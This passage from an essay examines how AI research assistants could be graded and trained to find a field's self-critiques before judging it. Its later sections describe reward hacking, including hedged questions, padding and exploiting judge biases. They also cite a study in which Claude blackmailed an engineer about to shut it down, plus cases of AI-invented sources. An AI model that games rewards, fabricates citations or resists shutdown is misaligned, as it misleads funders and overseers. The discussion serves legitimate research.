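The rule prevents unfair penalties but can't recover the critiques missing from the list. To find them, the organisers can collect all the objections in the assistants' reports that match nothing on the list, ask insiders whether anyone had published them, and add the published ones. They would then have to rescore every report against the longer list.

### When insiders disagree

The hardest label to assign is whether a reply has answered a critique. The critic and the defender may disagree, and each has an interest in the result. Deng and colleagues settled such conflicts between reviewers and authors by following the conference's meta-review, a senior reviewer's summary of the decision, but a research field has no equivalent of that senior reviewer.

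Agreement among reviewers isn't a reliable sign that a criticism is fair, either. In the checklist study, criticisms raised by two independent committees were no more likely to survive the manuscript check than those raised by only one. Yet the senior reviewers' notes included 56.5% of the issues that three or more reviewers had raised and 5.7% of those that only one had raised, whether or not the paper refuted them.

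The score can reflect disagreement among insiders. If three of five think a reply succeeded, an objection that ignores it counts as 0.6 of a stale objection. In the worked example, applying this to one of the three stale objections would lower staleness from 38% to 33%. The organisers should also publish how the score changes when they use only the critics' labels or only the defenders'. An assistant that ranks first under one set and last under the other has taken a side, and the average would hide this. When insiders disagree about whether a critique has been answered, a report that describes both positions and calls the matter disputed should get full marks.

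### When the grader makes the assistant's mistakes

Human experts can't read thousands of reports, so a language model will do most of the grading. It may have the same gaps in knowledge as the assistant. If both lack information about a reply to an objection, the assistant will call the objection open and the grader will mark that as correct. Kim and colleagues, in the study of *Nature*-family papers, found a 21% overlap between the criticisms of different AI reviewers, compared with 3% between human reviewers. AI reviewers that raise the same criticisms probably also miss many of the same problems.

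A good answer key removes much of this danger. Lin had six inexpensive model set-ups mark answers to exam questions. On a reliability scale where 1 means the choice of model makes no difference to the marks, they scored 0.88 with the full marking scheme and 0.89 with only the official answer. Without the official answer, reliability fell to 0.63 and the marks became more generous. More expensive models were no more reliable, and models showed no sign of favouring answers from their own family. The study covered only 24 questions, and exam questions have much clearer answers than research disputes. Still, the results are a reason to spend money on the insiders' list before spending it on a stronger grader.

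When an objection isn't on the key, the grader has to judge by itself whether it is true, so the choice of grader matters more. When Yang and colleagues compared two models' labels with a human audit, agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.31 to 0.58 for Gemma 3 and from 0.62 to 0.79 for Qwen3. The organisers should use a grader from a different developer than the assistant's and have people check a random sample of the grader's verdicts, including those where it found nothing wrong.

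Graders may also ignore their instructions. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) classifies the errors models made when judging research reports, and in 63.5% of them the model had used features outside the written criteria. Asking the grader many narrow questions, such as "does the report mention this critique, and where?", gives it less opportunity to do this than asking how fair the report is.

### When long reports win

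A report that lists every complaint anyone could make will include many of the field's self-critiques. Coverage therefore favours longer reports, and staleness doesn't fully correct for this because it is a share of the report's objections. If the report in the worked example added 12 trivial but true objections, its staleness would fall from 3 in 8 to 3 in 20 and its premise truth would rise, although it would still contain the same three unfair objections.

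The organisers can discourage padding in several ways. They can set a word limit and publish the number of stale objections alongside the share. They can count only objections that experts consider significant, as Kim and colleagues did when they rated importance separately from correctness. They can also count a critique as found only if the report gives its source and standing, so that a bare list of complaints gets no credit.

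They should then test whether length still affects the scores. *DEER* (2025), a benchmark for research reports, compared length with score across 800 reports and then within each of the 50 tasks, in case some tasks favoured long reports and others short ones. It found little association in most tasks.

However, a correlation with length doesn't prove that a grader is biased, because a longer answer can contain more of what the question asked for. In the exam study, longer answers to the same question tended to score higher, with correlations of 0.6 to 0.7, but Lin found no preference for length when comparing writers. To test for bias, the organisers can take a finished report, add a thousand words that contain no new critique, reply or source, and grade it again. If any of the four scores improves, the grader is rewarding length.

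## Training an assistant to search before it judges

A measure of fairness can also serve as a training signal, but training is expensive, so a developer should first test how much plain instructions can achieve. GiveWell, a charity evaluator that directs hundreds of millions of dollars a year, has tried this on its own research.

### Instructions and fixed procedures

GiveWell's *What We Learned from Using AI to Red Team Our Research* (2025) describes a trial, run from May to September 2025, that used AI to look for ways GiveWell's research could be wrong. Staff chose six areas of grantmaking, including bed nets, water chlorination and syphilis treatment. For each one, an AI in deep research mode wrote a 15-to-20-page summary of the academic literature. A second AI received this summary, GiveWell's own report and some internal documents. It was told to think of 20 to 30 criticisms, check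 whether the report already dealt with each one, estimate how much each mattered, and keep the best 15. Researchers then spent about an hour going through the results.

About 15% of the criticisms were useful. The rest were unlikely to affect GiveWell's conclusions or misunderstood its work. The AI cited focus groups in Kenya and Malawi that never took place, criticised data sources that GiveWell doesn't use, and estimated the size of effects without a solid basis. By December 2025, staff had the impression that newer models had raised the useful share to around 30%, though they had not retested systematically. GiveWell wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that telling the AI to check the report for each criticism reduced repeats but did not eliminate them, and that the AI could not usefully filter its own output.

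Across the six areas, GiveWell describes 17 issues that it thought worth pursuing. Its staff had already identified 11 of them, but the documents they gave the AI didn't mention those 11. GiveWell reasonably takes this as a sign that the AI can find real problems. But an outsider with the same documents would have thought GiveWell had overlooked all 17. An AI told to check whether a criticism is new can check only against the material it has, so the literature search, the first stage of the method, limits every later stage. For a research field, that search has to include the field's internal critiques as well as its findings.

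GiveWell developed its prompt by trial and error and doesn't know which parts of it helped. It also hasn't rigorously compared the method with having researchers spend the same time reading the literature. The AI was especially useful on topics staff hadn't read much about. It pointed them to unfamiliar studies on syphilis but rarely found anything new to them about bed nets.

In *GiveWell's AI red-teaming limitations aren't a model problem*, Todd blames the limitations on the use of one long prompt and divides the work among several agents instead. Each investigating agent is told what GiveWell already does and what not to re-examine, and a separate agent checks every citation. In a trial on water chlorination, 28 of 31 criticisms survived the system's own checks, though Todd concedes that these may be too lenient. The result isn't comparable with GiveWell's 15%, because GiveWell's researchers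 judged usefulness themselves and Todd used a different model. GiveWell has since replied that it now also has a multi-agent system, which works better than its original method.

In *DIAGPaper* (2026), one agent proposes a weakness in a paper, another defends the paper with evidence from its text, and they argue for up to three rounds. This should remove objections already answered in the paper. To do the same for a field, the defending agent would need a search tool, because the best reply to an objection is often in someone else's later work.

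A developer can change a fixed procedure in an afternoon and see from the log whether the model carried out each step. But the procedure can't make the model good at any of the steps, and GiveWell's experience suggests that a model will carry out a check without doing it well.

### Learning from example transcripts

Training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer collects transcripts of good work and trains the model to imitate them. A suitable transcript for this task would show an assistant listing a field's claims, searching for critiques, searching for replies to each critique, and only then writing a verdict. The developer would discard any transcript in which the assistant reached a verdict before searching or cited a critique without looking for a reply.

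In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) describe in unusual detail how to train a deep research agent. They started with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and had GPT-5 produce about 16,000 transcripts of reasoning, searches and final answers. Training the model to imitate these raised its average score on four tests of long reports from 31.9 to 53.9. Even 5% of the transcripts, about 800, raised scores substantially, and scores on long reports mostly levelled off once the model was trained on half of them. A developer might therefore need only several hundred good examples to teach an assistant the right order of steps.

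Quality is harder to ensure. When a question had a short known answer, Shao and colleagues discarded the transcripts that got it wrong. Long reports had no such answer, so they could filter those only by format, and a fluent transcript that missed the main critique would have stayed in the training set. Imitation also passes on the teacher's habits, and language models tend to cite less criticism than researchers do. With insiders' lists of self-critiques, the developer could keep only the transcripts that found most of the critiques listed.

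### Rewards for long reports

Reinforcement learning lets the model improve on its examples. The model writes several reports in answer to the same question, a scoring rule gives each one a reward, and training makes the higher-scoring reports more likely. In GRPO, the method that most of the studies below use, a report's influence depends on how it compares with the rest of its group. In the simplest version this is

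Aᵢ = rᵢ − r̄,

where rᵢ is the report's reward and r̄ is the group's average. If all the reports earn the same reward, every Aᵢ is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

The first search agents trained this way answered factual questions, and earned their reward if the final answer was right. An assessment of a field has no single right answer, so developers use a rubric reward instead. A judge model checks the report against a list of written criteria. Shao and colleagues compute

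S = Σ wₖjₖ / (sum of the positive weights),

where wₖ is the weight of criterion k and jₖ is 0, ½ or 1 depending on how well the report meets it. For the foundation's question, one criterion with a positive weight might be "mentions that insiders compared the tool with a simpler method". A criterion with a negative weight might be "states that nobody has made the comparison".

General criteria helped little. Shao and colleagues trained the model for 500 steps with one set of criteria for all questions, and its average score went from 54.7 to 54.8. The score rose on one test and fell on the other three. Criteria that a model wrote for each question from memory gave an average of 55.6, and criteria written after a web search gave 56.7. The differences are small, but their order makes sense, since criteria written from memory can't include a reply that was missing from the model's training data.

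In the full version of the method, the criteria change during training. At each step, a rubric-writing model reads all the answers to a question, along with the pages they drew on, and adds new criteria. Positive ones reward useful facts that some of the answers found, and negative ones penalize faults such as copying retrieved text word for word to make citations look accurate. The system then drops the added criteria on which every answer scored the same and keeps those that best separate good answers from bad. Training with these evolving rubrics raised scores by up to two points over training with fixed ones. The finished model averaged 65.6, against 64.9 for OpenAI's Deep Research, and cost about a thousandth as much per question. Both systems are from 2025, so the comparison is weak evidence about the best agents of late 2026.

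This method can miss self-critiques because the rubric-writing model learns about a field from an initial search and from what the answers found. If all of them missed a critique, the rubric won't include it. Insiders could list the missing critiques so that the rubric covers them, but the model still can't learn through GRPO from a criterion that no report meets. The developer could start with well-known disputes, where at least some reports find the reply, and move to obscure ones as the model improves.

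### PaperCritic

In *PaperCritic*, Ryu, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a model to criticise single papers, using a reward close to the one needed to assess a whole field. A criticism counts as sound if its premises are correct according to the criticised paper or to knowledge in the field, and as substantive if it raises at least moderate doubt about one of the paper's main claims or the central evidence for it.

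Precision is then the share of a review's criticisms that are both sound and substantive. Recall is the share of known good criticisms of the paper that the review covers. The reward combines them as

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

A review with a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.2 scores 0.32, while one with 0.5 on each measure scores 0.5, so the model can't score well if either is low.

To obtain the known good criticisms, Ryu and colleagues collected about 23,000 review points on 989 ICLR submissions from 2020 to 2023. People wrote 62% of the points and GPT-5.2 wrote the others. GPT-5.4 labelled them all and rated 27% as both sound and substantive. On a sample of 226 points, its labels correlated with those of three experts at 0.62, about as well as the experts' labels correlated with each other.

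But the labels are harsh on human reviewers. By the published percentages, GPT-5.4 withheld the label "sound" from 58% of the human points, compared with 23% of GPT-5.2's. This is partly because the 58% includes points on which GPT-5.4 gave no clear verdict. However, the graduate students in *ReviewScore* judged only 15% of the weaknesses human reviewers raised to be misinformed, so GPT-5.4 may also favor criticism written in the style of its own model family.

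PaperCritic, built on a small model with 4 billion parameters, reached an F1 of 45.1 on 100 test papers, up from 11.2 before training. The best conventional training method reached 23.7. Claude Opus 5 scored 39.1. It covered 74% of the known criticisms, against PaperCritic's 51%, but only 29% of what it wrote was sound and substantive. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 39.3, and PaperCritic's lead over it could be due to chance, since the 95% interval runs from −0.8 to 12.6 points. In a small trial, experts preferred PaperCritic's review to DeepSeek's for five of seven papers.

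Ryu and colleagues also removed or weakened parts of the reward one at a time. The scores are averages over papers, so the last column can't be calculated exactly from the other two.

| Reward used in training | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 47.4 | 51.4 | 45.1 |
| No credit for coverage | 65.0 | 10.3 | 13.2 |
| No check for soundness | 13.1 | 53.0 | 17.6 |
| No check for substance | 52.8 | 35.2 | 36.1 |
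| Weaker model checks soundness | 20.4 | 33.6 | 19.7 |

Without credit for coverage, the model covered only a tenth of the known criticisms, though what it said was usually right. Removing the soundness check left coverage unchanged but filled the reviews with false or minor objections. A poor soundness judge was almost as bad as none. This matters for judging fields, where it is much harder to establish whether an objection is true.

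Ryu and colleagues excluded criticisms that cite other work, so PaperCritic judges a paper mainly by its own text. Its training never required it to check whether someone had already made or answered an objection, which is a large gap for an assistant that should search before it judges.

### Learning from authors' replies

*GoodPoint* (Mun, Jung and colleagues, 2026) used authors' public replies to conference reviewers as labels. GPT-4.1 read the discussions of about 19,000 ICLR papers and recorded whether the authors agreed with each criticism and whether they promised to act on it. Mun and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B to write criticisms like those that authors had both agreed with and promised to act on. Thirteen researchers judged criticisms of their own papers and accepted 58% of the trained model's as valid, up from 42% before training. Gemini 3 Flash, a stronger model without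 this training, reached 72%.

Language models were also more likely than people to object to something the paper already covered. Authors rejected 1.3% of human reviewers' points, and between 4.6% and 24.2% of the models' points, by referring to existing text. These models were given the whole paper, so an assistant that has to search for the answer will probably do worse.

In *ActReview*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead have GPT-5.4 use the reply to rewrite the reviewer's complaint as a specific diagnosis with advice on how to fix the problem. They train a model to produce the diagnosis and advice from the paper alone. They then compare several rewards, with GPT-5.4 as the judge.

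| Training | Diagnosis | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 59.4 | 62.8 |
| Plus reward from one fixed rubric | 60.7 | 61.0 |
| Plus reward from a judge without a rubric | 65.1 | 68.7 |
| Plus reward from a rubric for each weakness | 69.3 | 73.4 |

As in *DR Tulu*, a fixed rubric brought little improvement. GPT-5.4 also generated the training data and the rubrics, so the scores may partly reflect its biases. In blind comparisons, people rated the final model about equal to GPT-5.1 on technical accuracy and slightly better overall.

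Whether authors accept a criticism is a poor guide to whether it still holds after their reply. Authors who want a better score have reason to concede harmless points and dispute fatal ones. Mun and colleagues acknowledge that time pressure and review incentives shape authors' responses. In their data, two annotators agreed on 87% of the labels for whether authors had accepted a point, but one label was so common that chance alone would have produced the same agreement. *ActReview* keeps only weaknesses that a revision can address, which leaves out deep conceptual disagreements and flaws that can't be fixed.

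An assistant trained on such data would learn insiders' reluctance to question a field's central assumption. The labels should come from people who have read both sides and belong to neither, so that the assistant learns which criticisms remain valid after rebuttal. The examples should include sound critiques that authors dismissed and plausible ones that a good reply refuted.

### A proposed reward

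No published study appears to have trained an assistant to find and weigh a field's self-critiques. The reward below is therefore a proposal, and its weights are only illustrative:

R = ½(c/C) + ½(a/A) − 0.2b − 0.5f.

- C is the number of self-critiques on the insiders' list, and c is the number that the report describes with a real source and the correct standing.
- A is the number of replies on the list, and a is the number that the report describes, again with a source.
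- b is the number of objections that the report presents as open although they rest on a false premise or the field has answered them.
- f is the number of sources that don't exist.

The penalties use counts, not shares, to discourage padding. Suppose the insiders' list for the foundation's hypothetical tool is this:

| Self-critique | Reply | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| A simpler method does better on several tasks | The tool serves a different purpose | Accepted, and the field narrowed its claims |
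| Results change from one run to the next | A later version fixed this | Answered |
| People disagree about how to name what the tool finds | None | Unanswered |
| Nobody has tried the tool on a large model | None | Unanswered |

An assistant that searched before judging might write:

> Researchers in the field showed that a simpler method does better on several tasks. Two groups replied that the tool serves a different purpose, and most of the field now promises less. The main open problem is that people disagree about how to name what the tool finds. We recommend a small grant to test whether people can name these findings consistently.

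An assistant that judged first might write:

> Nobody has compared the tool with a simpler method. Its results also change between runs, so users can't rely on it. Harlow and Singh (2025) tried it on a large model and found nothing of value. We recommend against funding.

Assume that the searching assistant linked its claims to the right papers, and that Harlow and Singh (2025) does not exist. The first report describes two of the four critiques and one of the two replies, and makes no bad objections, so

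R = ½(2/4) + ½(1/2) = 0.50.

The second report earns nothing for the critiques. It mentions the unstable results, but without a source and as if the problem were still open. It has two bad objections and one invented source, so

R = 0 + 0 − 0.2 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = −0.90.

If these two reports made up a whole GRPO group, their average score would be −0.20. The first report would get a weight of +0.70 and the second −0.70, so training would push the model towards the first and away from the second.

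### How an assistant could game the reward

Suppose a third report lists all four critiques and both replies with their sources, then concludes that reasonable people may disagree. It scores 1.00, twice as much as the report that gave the foundation useful advice, because the reward as written gives credit for a complete list but not for a judgement.

There is evidence that training exploits this kind of weakness. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions and had strong judges compare answers from before and after training. Judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model, while those who saw no rubric preferred the original. The trained model improved mostly on criteria that can be met by including something in the answer, while its answers became less accurate, less concise and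 less relevant.

To discourage an assistant from listing critiques without using them, the developer can withhold all positive credit from a report unless it makes a recommendation and says which critiques the recommendation depends on. But a report could still name critiques that had no effect on its recommendation. A better test is to run the assistant on two versions of a saved archive, one with the field's replies to the critiques and one without. If an important reply is missing, the verdict should usually be harsher. If the verdict is the same both times, the assistant wasn't using the replies it found.

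The rule must not force a verdict where the evidence supports none. Ma and colleagues tested their model on a similar problem, whether to criticise a paper for a particular weakness. The model correctly declined in 78% of 360 cases where the paper did not have the weakness, and answered in 95% of the cases where it did. A developer could measure the same two rates for verdicts on fields by including in the test some disputes that insiders and outsiders agree are unsettled.

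If the judge is careless, an assistant can write that "some insiders have raised concerns about evaluation" and get credit for a specific critique it never found. Mahmoud and colleagues measured how often training judges give undeserved credit. At regular intervals, they had three stronger judges check the criteria that the training judge had newly credited. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, all three rejected 39% of the new credits on medical questions early in training and 65% by the end. With a stronger training judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. Both training judges mistakenly accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, implied a point without stating it, or were merely on the right topic.

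Requiring quotations that software can check, as in the NeurIPS checklist study, would block most of these tricks, including attributing an invented objection to a real paper. People should still check a sample for quotations taken out of context.

The penalty for bad objections encourages hedging, which a model can learn quickly. Reinforcement learning raised the share of PaperCritic's criticisms containing "can you", as in a request for more evidence, from 0% to 72%, and the share containing "but it is unclear that" from 0.3% to 42%. The judge rated criticisms with these phrases sound more often than those without, probably because a question makes few claims that could be false. An assistant could likewise avoid the penalty by writing that "it is unclear whether anyone has compared the tool with a simpler method". The developer should therefore count a question as a bad objection if the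 field has already answered it, as *ReviewScore* does for single papers.

An assistant could also raise no objections, or treat every reply to an objection as successful. To prevent it from accepting every reply, the same penalty of 0.2 should apply when a report presents an open objection as answered, and the training set should include disputes in which the best-known reply fails.

Some exploits will be unexpected. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the judge's score as the sum of true quality, the judge's biases and random noise. A model can raise its score by exploiting those biases, which include a preference for long answers and flattery. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) checks for this every 20 training steps by having both the training judge and a stronger judge from a different model family grade answers to unfamiliar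 questions. A growing gap between their scores suggests that the model is learning to exploit the training judge's biases. The stronger judge can be wrong too, so the developer should also ask a few researchers to read whole reports without the rubric and say which one they would rather give to a funder.

### Rewarding the search or the report

The proposed reward depends only on the finished report. *ARBOR* (2026) describes a drawback of this approach for search agents in general. If one agent reaches an answer through careful searches and another stumbles on it after several detours, both get the same reward. An assistant that finds a critique but leaves it out of its report also gets the same reward as one that never finds it.

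Developers have tried several ways to reward the search steps themselves. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026) describes two. One measures how much each retrieval raises the model's estimated probability of the correct answer, and the other compares the agent's results with those a stronger model's queries would have returned. For a field assessment, the developer could reward the assistant each time it opens a critique or reply on the insiders' list.

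A reward for searching can become a goal in itself, so that the assistant runs many searches and ignores what they return. *OASES* (2026) limits this by rewarding each step only for the progress it makes towards answering the question. If Vₜ is the agent's estimated ability to answer after step t, the step earns Vₜ − Vₜ₋₁, and the rewards add up to

(V₁ − V₀) + (V₂ − V₁) + … + (V_T − V_{T−1}) = V_T − V₀.

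The total depends only on where the search begins and ends. If V were the number of listed critiques and replies the assistant had opened, ten more searches that found nothing new would add nothing to the total.

It isn't clear that rewarding the search helps much. *InfoAgent* (2025) reports testing a bonus for retrieving useful material when the final answer was wrong, capped so that only a correct answer could earn the top score. The paper suggests that its training questions were simple enough that rewarding correct answers taught most of the skills. Shao and colleagues got comparable results with and without their separate reward for citations. In *PaperCritic*, rewarding each criticism instead of the whole review lowered F1 from 45.1 to 37.1, though that version also had to write its criticisms one at a time.

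These results may not apply to a long search. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) points out that earlier work tested step rewards mainly on questions that need only a few searches, though step rewards should matter most in tasks with dozens of steps. Assessing a field is such a task. A reasonable compromise is to base most of the reward on the report and add a small bonus for opening critiques and replies during the search. The bonus would matter most early in training, when the finished reports are too poor to earn any reward.

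Neither kind of reward guarantees that the assistant will search before it judges. An assistant that remembers a dispute from its training data could reach a verdict at once and then search for sources to support it. Training on disputes newer than the model's cutoff, like those in the test set described earlier, removes this shortcut. The developer could also penalise transcripts that state a verdict before the first search, but the model might learn only to keep its early verdict out of the transcript. The pair of archives is harder to game, because it tests whether the search could still change the assistant's verdict.

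### Would the habit carry over?

An assistant may learn to search well in the fields it was trained on but not in others. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, found a similar problem in Anthropic's training on ethical behaviour. Their tests placed Claude in fictional dilemmas, such as a chance to blackmail an engineer who was about to shut it down. Training it on about 10,000 transcripts of an assistant behaving well in similar dilemmas reduced misbehaviour on the tests only from 22% to 15%. When the transcripts also showed the assistant reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%.

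But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes a problem harder to detect without doing much to solve it. A very different set of examples, in which a user faced the dilemma and Claude gave thoughtful advice, worked better. Training on 3 million tokens (pieces of text) of these examples improved the model's test results as much as 85 million tokens of imitation dilemmas had, and the model also did better on a broader audit. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that it helps to vary the training data and to teach the reasons for good behaviour as well as the behaviour itself.

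The parallel with research reports is loose, since ethical conduct differs from literature searching and most of the experiments used two older Claude models. But the same failure could happen. Suppose the developer trains an assistant only on machine learning methods. It learns to search for a method's name with "negative results" and to read the reviews on OpenReview. Then someone asks it about a field whose members argue in books and forum comments. It runs the same searches, finds nothing, and reports that the field has no self-criticism. Testing it on more machine learning methods wouldn't reveal the problem.

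The equivalent of the advice examples might be a conversation in which a programme officer is about to reject an applicant because of a well-known objection. The assistant explains why the officer should first find out how the field responded, and suggests where that response would have been published. Such examples teach the purpose of the search, which is the same in every field even though the places to look differ.

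PaperCritic provides some more hopeful evidence. It was trained only on ICLR submissions, but its F1 on papers from *Nature* and related journals rose from 22.7 to 58.7. It also improved at reviewing computer code (from 7.2 to 10.5) and at finding legal faults in contracts (from 13.8 to 20.1). Imitation alone had made it worse at both, but reinforcement learning more than made up the loss. However, in all of these tasks the model criticises a document it is given, and none requires it to find out what other people have already said.

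To test whether the assistant has learned to search before judging, the developer would have to keep whole fields out of training, including some that publish their self-criticism in unfamiliar places. Some of the test requests should not mention criticism, such as a request for a two-page overview of a field. Others should cover fields with no published self-critiques, where the assistant should say what it searched and that it found none. If the assistant does better on new machine learning disputes but not on these tests, it has not learned a general habit of searching first.

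## Judging AI alignment agendas

Alignment agendas are hard for any research assistant to judge, partly because much of the debate about them takes place in forum posts and comments, and some is never written down. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts, held between March 2023 and February 2024 partly because many of the field's ideas existed only "in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations". The experts disagreed on more of the big questions than an outsider might expect. They named many mistakes the field had made, such as relying too much on theory and thinking too little independently, but didn't reach a consensus. Many also criticised the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a historically influential organisation. Nobody from MIRI was available for an interview, so an assistant that found only this source would have the criticism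 without MIRI's reply.

Many agendas also include claims about AI systems that don't exist yet. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, point out that researchers can't safely release a dangerous AI to see whether it misbehaves. Researchers instead study substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and then have to judge what the results imply, so two people can accept every result and still disagree about whether the agenda will work.

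Positions and even names change quickly. A well-known annual catalogue of the field listed "Sparse Autoencoders" in its 2024 edition and "Sparse Coding" in 2025, so an assistant that searched for only one name could miss an entry.

### The Shallow Review's lists of critiques

The catalogue's latest edition, Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, is the closest thing alignment has to a public list of self-critiques. It covers about 70 agendas and 800 links, mostly from the year to November 2025, and aims in part to tell new researchers the "standing critiques" of each agenda. The reviewers looked for these critiques through links between forum posts, Google Scholar citations, a web tool that tracks links, and manual searches. They say that they aren't specialists in most of the agendas, that they spent about two hours on each entry, and that their coverage of critiques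 is probably "severely lacking".

Criticism of these agendas is scattered. For Scientist AI, a plan for powerful AI that models the world without acting in it, Arb Research calls critiques "hard to find" and points to a comment. For asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that a safety method would work given enough resources, the only critique it lists is a passage in the researchers' own published agenda. It lists no critiques for several other agendas.

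The entry for sparse coding, the agenda that includes sparse autoencoders, is much fuller. It states the agenda's aim and how achieving it is meant to help, which is by identifying deception and other misbehaviour. It also gives an estimate of 50 to 100 people working on the agenda full time, links to 44 papers and posts, and lists five critiques.

| Critique listed for sparse coding | Objection |
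|---|---|
| *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks* | The features did badly on a practical task |
| *Why Not Just Train For Interpretability?* | Developers could make models easier to read from the start |
| *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* | Results vary between training runs |
| *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* | The method also appears to work on models that have learned nothing |
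| *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising* | Enthusiasm went too far |

This would be a good start for the foundation's assistant, but it would mislead an assistant that stopped there. Of the three critical tests from early 2025, only Google DeepMind's appears among the critiques. The version on the review's own website, *Sparse Coding*, lists the critical probing study by Kantamneni and colleagues under "outputs", alongside papers that use or improve the method. It also lists the reply to AxBench by Arad and colleagues there but omits AxBench itself, so a reader would find the defence without the criticism it answers. The entry doesn't indicate which critiques still hold, so the assistant would have to work that out for itself.

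### The critique that did not exist

The review also had an entry for AE Studio, a company that looks for neglected alignment ideas. After publication, a commenter who referred to the company's work as "our" work reported that the critique listed there, "The 'Alignment Bonus' is a Dangerous Mirage", did not seem to exist. Its link was a placeholder with "example critique" in the address. The three papers listed as AE Studio's outputs had invented titles, though their links led to real work. The commenter suspected that a language model had produced the errors and couldn't tell how many other sections had the same problem.

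Arb Research had used language models to collect and sort links, extract details such as titles, and format the text. According to the review's methods section, each model did "one simple task at a time" and people closely reviewed the results. When another reader asked how much AI had contributed to the post, the authors pointed to this account and said they had written the review entirely themselves. That may well be true of the prose, since an invented title could have come in while a model was extracting details or formatting. But ten friends had reviewed the draft, and the authors had also asked 50 researchers for a quick check, and none of this caught the invented critique, which anyone could have exposed by clicking its link.

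By July 2026, the corrected entry gave the three real titles and left the critiques field blank. A blank field can mean that nobody has criticised an agenda or that the entry's authors found no criticism. An assistant should assume the second and search again.

### Does scepticism without reasons count?

A real critique can still have little substance. In a comment on the 2024 edition, a reader asked the authors to remove Adam Gleave's critique of guaranteed-safe AI, an agenda that aims to prove that an AI's outputs are safe. Gleave, an AI safety researcher, had written that he was "unconvinced of the tractability" of the ambitious versions, and that some of the more tractable work seemed to avoid the hard parts of the problem. The reader objected that Gleave gave no reasons for either view, and that including the critique diluted the more thoughtful ones.

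Gleave's objection was kept because he was contributing to the project he doubted, but a footnote gives the reader's complaint. This was a sensible compromise. A supporter's doubts are some evidence, since he has less reason than a rival to run the project down. But nobody can rebut an objection that has no argument, so an assistant that counted it as "unanswered" would hold it against the agenda indefinitely. The assistant should record such a remark as an expert's opinion, give it a little weight, and look for the reasons elsewhere.

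The same reader had also complained about a comment by Nate Soares, which the review listed as a critique of guaranteed-safe AI. Soares had written that he was only trying to summarise the plan. The 2025 edition no longer lists that comment but still lists Gleave's.

### Claims that experiments can't settle

In an essay on automating alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people can check it. People can check some research by whether a number goes up, such as a benchmark score. In what he calls normal science, researchers also have to interpret results, but they can test their interpretations with further experiments and sometimes with formal proofs. In conceptual research, people can only think about a claim and argue over it. His examples of conceptual research include early papers on AI debate, in which two AIs argue opposite sides so that a weaker judge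 can find the truth, and Google DeepMind's overall approach to safety.

Carlsmith argues that people have judged research well when they had experiments or proofs, and fairly poorly when they didn't, as persistent disagreements in philosophy and politics suggest. He therefore expects conceptual alignment research to be the hardest kind to evaluate, and so perhaps the hardest to automate.

An AI judge has the same difficulty, because its developer needs to know which of its verdicts were right. The developer can test a verdict that linear probes beat sparse autoencoders on some dataset by running the comparison. But if the verdict is that debate would fail between AIs far more capable than the debate's judge, the developer can only ask experts, and Carlsmith notes that they disagree about which existing alignment research is good. Training the AI judge on one group's opinions would mostly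 teach it to agree with that group.

Carlsmith sees some reasons for optimism. He thinks the best models are already decent at philosophy, and he points out that conceptual work doesn't have to wait for slow experiments. Some once-theoretical claims have also become testable, including claims about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training to protect goals of its own. A developer could use such claims to check an AI judge by showing it the arguments from before the experiments and comparing its verdict with the results. This check would cover only claims that turned out to be testable, which may be easier to judge.

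Carlsmith considers experimental alignment research about as hard to evaluate as biology or physics. Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, are less confident. They reply, in effect, that scientists in those fields can recover from mistakes by trying again, whereas a mistaken belief that a powerful AI is safe could lead to a catastrophe before anyone noticed. The disagreement depends mainly on how much experiments on today's models reveal about later ones. An assistant can't settle that by reading more carefully, so it should state what it assumes.

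The field's internal critics also warn against treating studies that share a weakness as independent evidence. Suppose five studies support an agenda and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five are wrong is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. If they all rest on one assumption that has a 20% chance of being false, that chance is at least 1 in 5. The assistant should therefore list the assumptions the studies share before it counts the studies.

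According to Bowkis and colleagues, debate may fail because it has no good way to combine correlated evidence. Co-author Geoffrey Irving was the lead author of the 2018 paper on AI safety via debate, so this is a self-critique from one of the people who know the method best. But it appears in a paper about automating research, so a search for critiques of debate could easily miss it. The Shallow Review's entry on debate, which predates that paper, lists one critique, from 2022.

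### What Anthropic chose to automate

Two Anthropic projects in 2026 built automated alignment researchers, AI agents that propose ideas, run experiments and learn from the results. Both avoided the problem of conceptual research by choosing tasks with a score.

In April, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave the agents the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. This imitates a future in which people have to supervise AI more capable than they are. They chose it because it is "outcome-gradable", and because handing over well-specified problems would free people for vaguer ones that need human judgement. The score is the share of a performance gap that a method recovers,

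(s − w) / (c − w),

where s is the strong model's accuracy, w is the weak model's, and c is what the strong model achieves with correct labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23. Nine Claude agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. But when the team tried one of the best ideas on Anthropic's production system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

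In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had agents reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They gave three reasons for the choice:

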